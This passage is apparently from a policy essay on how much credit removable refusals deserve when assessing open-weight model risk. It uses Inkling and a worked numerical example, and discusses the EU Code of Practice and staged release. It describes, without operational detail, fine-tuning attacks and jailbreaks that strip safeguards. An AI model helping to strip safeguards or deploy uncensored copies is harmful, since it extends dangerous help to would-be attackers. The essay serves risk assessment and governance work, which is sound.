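The value of f matters much more, and it probably depends on the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling takes up almost two terabytes. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* mentions a compressed version, which at four bits per parameter would need about 490 gigabytes, still far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Inkling-Small would need about 140 gigabytes at the same precision. If only 5% of the remaining 950 people could run a modified copy, the total would be about 98 instead of 620. But someone could run the modified model on rented servers and offer it through a website, so visitors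 wouldn't need the hardware themselves.

The table compares what three possible rules would count with what would happen under the original assumptions.

| Rule | People the rule counts as able to get help | People who would get help |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1,000 | 50 without a public copy, 620 with one |
| Partial credit, set on release day | 50 | 50 without a public copy, 620 with one |
| Full credit after passing attack tests | 0 | 0 if the tests were right, up to 620 if they missed an attack |

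### No credit

Concordia AI and Z.AI take this position in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and judge a model by "the capability that a downstream well-resourced actor can extract" from it. They recommend unrestricted publication only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. They also want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody controls where it runs. Thinking Machines reasoned about Inkling in much the same way, as OpenAI had about gpt-oss.

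In the example, this rule counts 380 people too many. That overcount could keep a useful model private, and researchers and small companies would then lose access to it. But the rule still allows developers to publish some models that people can strip of refusals. If a stripped model's answers are no more useful to a criminal than a textbook, the added risk is close to zero even if all 1,000 people have them. The developer can then argue for publishing the model without relying on refusals, as Thinking Machines does for Inkling.

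A no-credit rule also avoids giving the most capable models the largest reduction in assessed risk. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides tools for testing open models both with their safeguards and under attempts to remove them. The difference between the results, called the safety gap, is the dangerous ability that the safeguards hide. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. If a framework subtracted the hidden ability from a model's assessed risk, larger models would get larger reductions, even though they would do more harm if their safeguards failed.

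The toolkit's developers also noted in July 2025 that, judging by public information, leading open-weight developers did not run rigorous safety tests of their models. OpenAI published its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss shortly afterward.

### Partial credit

The argument for counting refusals as partial risk mitigation is that removing them takes effort and most people never try. None of the frameworks discussed here lowers a model's risk rating for that reason. Concordia AI and Z.AI come closest when they remark that add-on filters "deter unsophisticated actors", but they don't use this to lower the rating.

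Their framework gives the argument some support. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This expectation holds only until one of those groups publishes a copy with the refusals removed.

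A developer who calculated the discount on release day would set it at 95%, because the refusals stop 950 of the 1,000 people. Suppose a modified copy appears after two weeks, and the 1,000 people seek help at an even rate over the year. The average share stopped is then

(2/52) × 95% + (50/52) × 38% ≈ 40%.

Giving partial credit would therefore require forecasting how quickly a copy will spread and how many people will use it, and nobody seems to have good figures for either.

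The number of people stopped is also a poor measure for some harms. Each extra person who misuses a model for online harassment probably does some additional damage, so stopping 38% of them is worthwhile, but a single successful attack with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 people have the skills to carry out such an attack, and all ten are among the 50 who can remove refusals. The refusals would stop 950 people, but none of those ten. A biologist who knows nothing about machine learning would be easier to stop, at least until a copy with the refusals removed appeared.

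The claim that most users never remove refusals is also less reassuring for a model that people are supposed to customise. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite research showing that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken refusals. A company that adapts Inkling on Tinker or its own computers could therefore make the model less cautious without meaning to.

Counting refusals as partial mitigation makes most sense for harms that the user doesn't intend. Someone in distress who talks to an app built on Inkling is unlikely to first download a version without the safety training. If the app's developer has kept that training, the model's refusal to encourage self-harm protects the user. A framework could count refusals for this kind of risk but ignore them when assessing help with weapons.

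### Full credit after attack tests

The clearest official basis for this position is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice. It lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety measure, and it requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A developer could reasonably conclude that refusals count in full if they survive such attacks, although the Code has no formula for crediting safety measures. Meta's framework also accepts refusals that pass tests, and its biology example uses a pass mark of 40% under attack.

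In the worked example, this rule would treat a model that passed as helping none of the 1,000 people. Suppose, though, that there is a 30% chance that the testers missed an attack that works, and that someone later finds it and publishes a modified copy. The expected number of people who get help is then

0.3 × 620 = 186.

For the refusals to stop at least 950 people on average, the chance of a missed attack would have to be no more than about 8%, since 0.08 × 620 ≈ 50. This would be hard to show with current tests. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that test methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Testers also have to finish before the release, while outsiders can keep trying new attacks for years.

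Giving refusals full credit or no credit may currently lead to the same decisions. If the attack tests include serious fine-tuning, existing refusals fail, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' tests, and so get no credit under either approach. The two approaches would differ if somebody invented a safeguard that outsiders couldn't remove. A developer might then make its own non-refusing version from a private checkpoint and find dangerous abilities that nobody could reach through the published weights. Ignoring the safeguard would then be unreasonable. Concordia AI and Z.AI's rule would allow such a safeguard to count, because the rule concerns what an outsider can extract, and they accept that the remaining risk depends on whether safety training survives further training.

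Thinking Machines would rather look for a different kind of safeguard. It suggests that dangerous biological ability depends partly on specific protocols and experimental results, which a developer could leave out of the training data. It cites *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, as early evidence. The company admits that a model with good general reasoning might work out the missing material. If filtering did work, however, a developer wouldn't need credit for refusals, because tests of the filtered model would already show its lower ability.

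### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on marginal risk, as Kyutai did when it published its second voice-cloning model. It concluded that Inkling and Inkling-Small did not extend the range of dangerous abilities available in open models or meaningfully broaden access to them, because people could already download models at least as strong in those areas. The company didn't consider this sufficient, so it also asked whether features such as image and audio input or easy customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use.

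A developer can make this argument without counting refusals as protection, by comparing its own model with existing ones after refusals have been removed from all of them. Suppose an older model without refusals already helps 600 of the 1,000 people, and the new one would help those 600 and 20 more. Keeping the new model private would change the outcome for only those 20, and it would deny the model to everyone who wanted it for honest work.

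For a single release, that reasoning is sound if the comparison is accurate, but it becomes a problem when every developer uses it. If ten more developers each release a model that adds 20 people, or 2% of the original 1,000, the number who can get harmful help rises from 620 to 820. Özcan and colleagues make this objection to OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, calling its comparison with existing models a "moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

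An open model can also help train later ones. According to Axios, the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Other developers can now train on Inkling's output in the same way. A comparison made on release day leaves out what the new model contributes to later ones.

Concordia AI and Z.AI keep the comparison but combine it with absolute limits, which they call red lines, to limit the drift. They also want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk requires a different threshold, and to retest a model after a material change in its training data, architecture, tools or form of release. They would apply the strictest testing to open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks to models well below that level.

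Changes in the baseline can also make the same model less dangerous, for example if software companies fix their systems or DNA suppliers screen orders better. Thinking Machines makes this point about models that a developer holds back for now. Improved defences can then justify a later release, and they are a much better reason for it than another company having already published something similar.

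Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how effective safeguards for open models will be and how much risk these models add compared with closed ones. The developer making the comparison usually wants to publish the model, so it helps if others can check the baseline. Thinking Machines would have made its baseline easier to check by naming the models it used.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling learned from 45 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

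6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵.

This rough estimate puts Inkling just over the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had written their rules for about 5 to 15 companies, and they already thought the threshold might soon cover too many models.

The Code does not set a fixed refusal rate that models must meet. Developers have to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they plan to release the model, so a safeguard that is adequate behind an API may not be enough for downloadable weights. The Code leaves which attacks to test, and what counts as "sufficiently robust", largely to the developer's framework and the regulator's judgement.

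Several other provisions make it hard to rely on refusals that come off easily:

- The definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the risk assessment has to cover those versions as well.
- Developers must add a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling the safeguards.
- They must report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model at its full ability.
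- Outside evaluators should normally get access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- The list of possible sources of risk includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and the way a developer releases its model.

Together, these provisions come close to denying any credit for ordinary refusal training, but they still allow a developer to argue that a stronger safeguard deserves credit.

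The Code fits open-weight models less well after their weights are published. If a model's risk becomes unacceptable, the developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but cannot do so for copies already downloaded. The requirement that developers identify in advance what would invalidate the safety case is more useful. If a model relies on refusals, an obvious example would be someone releasing a working copy without them.

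The Code also applies the idea of marginal risk to weight theft. Companies normally have to protect a model's weights from theft, but the Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Each more capable open release therefore exempts more closed models. The exemption makes sense if thieves only want the most capable model available, but a model that is less capable overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

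Another clause reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes and can demonstrate the safety of the largest. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full risk assessment, and the company must know enough about how the reference model works. These conditions set a firmer baseline than any model available for download, although they let some older models qualify without a new assessment.

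The Chinese standards committee TC260 has called for closer cooperation between model providers and open-source communities. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that the committee wants them to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. These measures may help honest users, but they don't determine how much a refusal should count as risk mitigation.

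Responsibility for modified copies is also unsettled. Under the EU rules, someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk can become its legal provider. That could cover a company that removes a model's refusals and sells the modified version. Regulators would probably struggle to enforce the rule against an anonymous uploader in another country.

### Staged release and common standards

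Thinking Machines proposes opening powerful models in steps. A developer could first give a limited group access through an API, then open the service to the public while monitoring its use, and publish the weights last. Between those steps, it could let customers fine-tune the model with their own data on its servers, where it could still watch for misuse and cut off access. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this idea because it sells such a service, but hosted fine-tuning does give developers more control than publishing the weights.

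During early access, security teams could find and repair weaknesses before criminals had the model, and approved researchers could examine its internals. By monitoring public use, the company would see what people try to misuse the model for. Hosted fine-tuning can also override safeguards, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out, so the company would have to monitor it closely.

Z.AI followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Citing possible misuse, it first let approved security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes releasing models to progressively larger groups, or giving auditors full access before publication.

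Staging delays the problem of removable refusals but doesn't solve it. In the worked example, a six-month delay might keep most of the 1,000 people from getting help until the developer publishes the weights. Once someone releases a copy without the refusals, 620 of them can still get it. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to make the help less useful, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the model can find, but worth much less if they don't.

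A staged plan therefore needs conditions for stopping as well as for moving on. Thinking Machines hasn't set any yet. It promises a more detailed framework, and its open questions include what evidence should justify each step and how to measure whether society is ready. Until it answers them, outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to keep Inkling private.

Özcan and colleagues propose that some models should never be released openly. They suggest that only approved researchers be allowed to download advanced models with clear scientific value, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated environment for running experiments without obtaining the weights. They accept that a few models might become too dangerous for any of these arrangements. Restricted downloads also need good security, because one leaked copy would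 have the same effect as an open release.

They want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. One company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek's downloadable R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but a common test could have settled the question.

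For open-weight models, such a standard would have to specify which attacks testers must try, how much data and computing power they may use, and which older models they should compare the results with. Without the first two, a developer could pass by testing its refusals against weak attacks. Developers could also still justify each release by pointing to the previous one, unless the standard fixed the list of older models.
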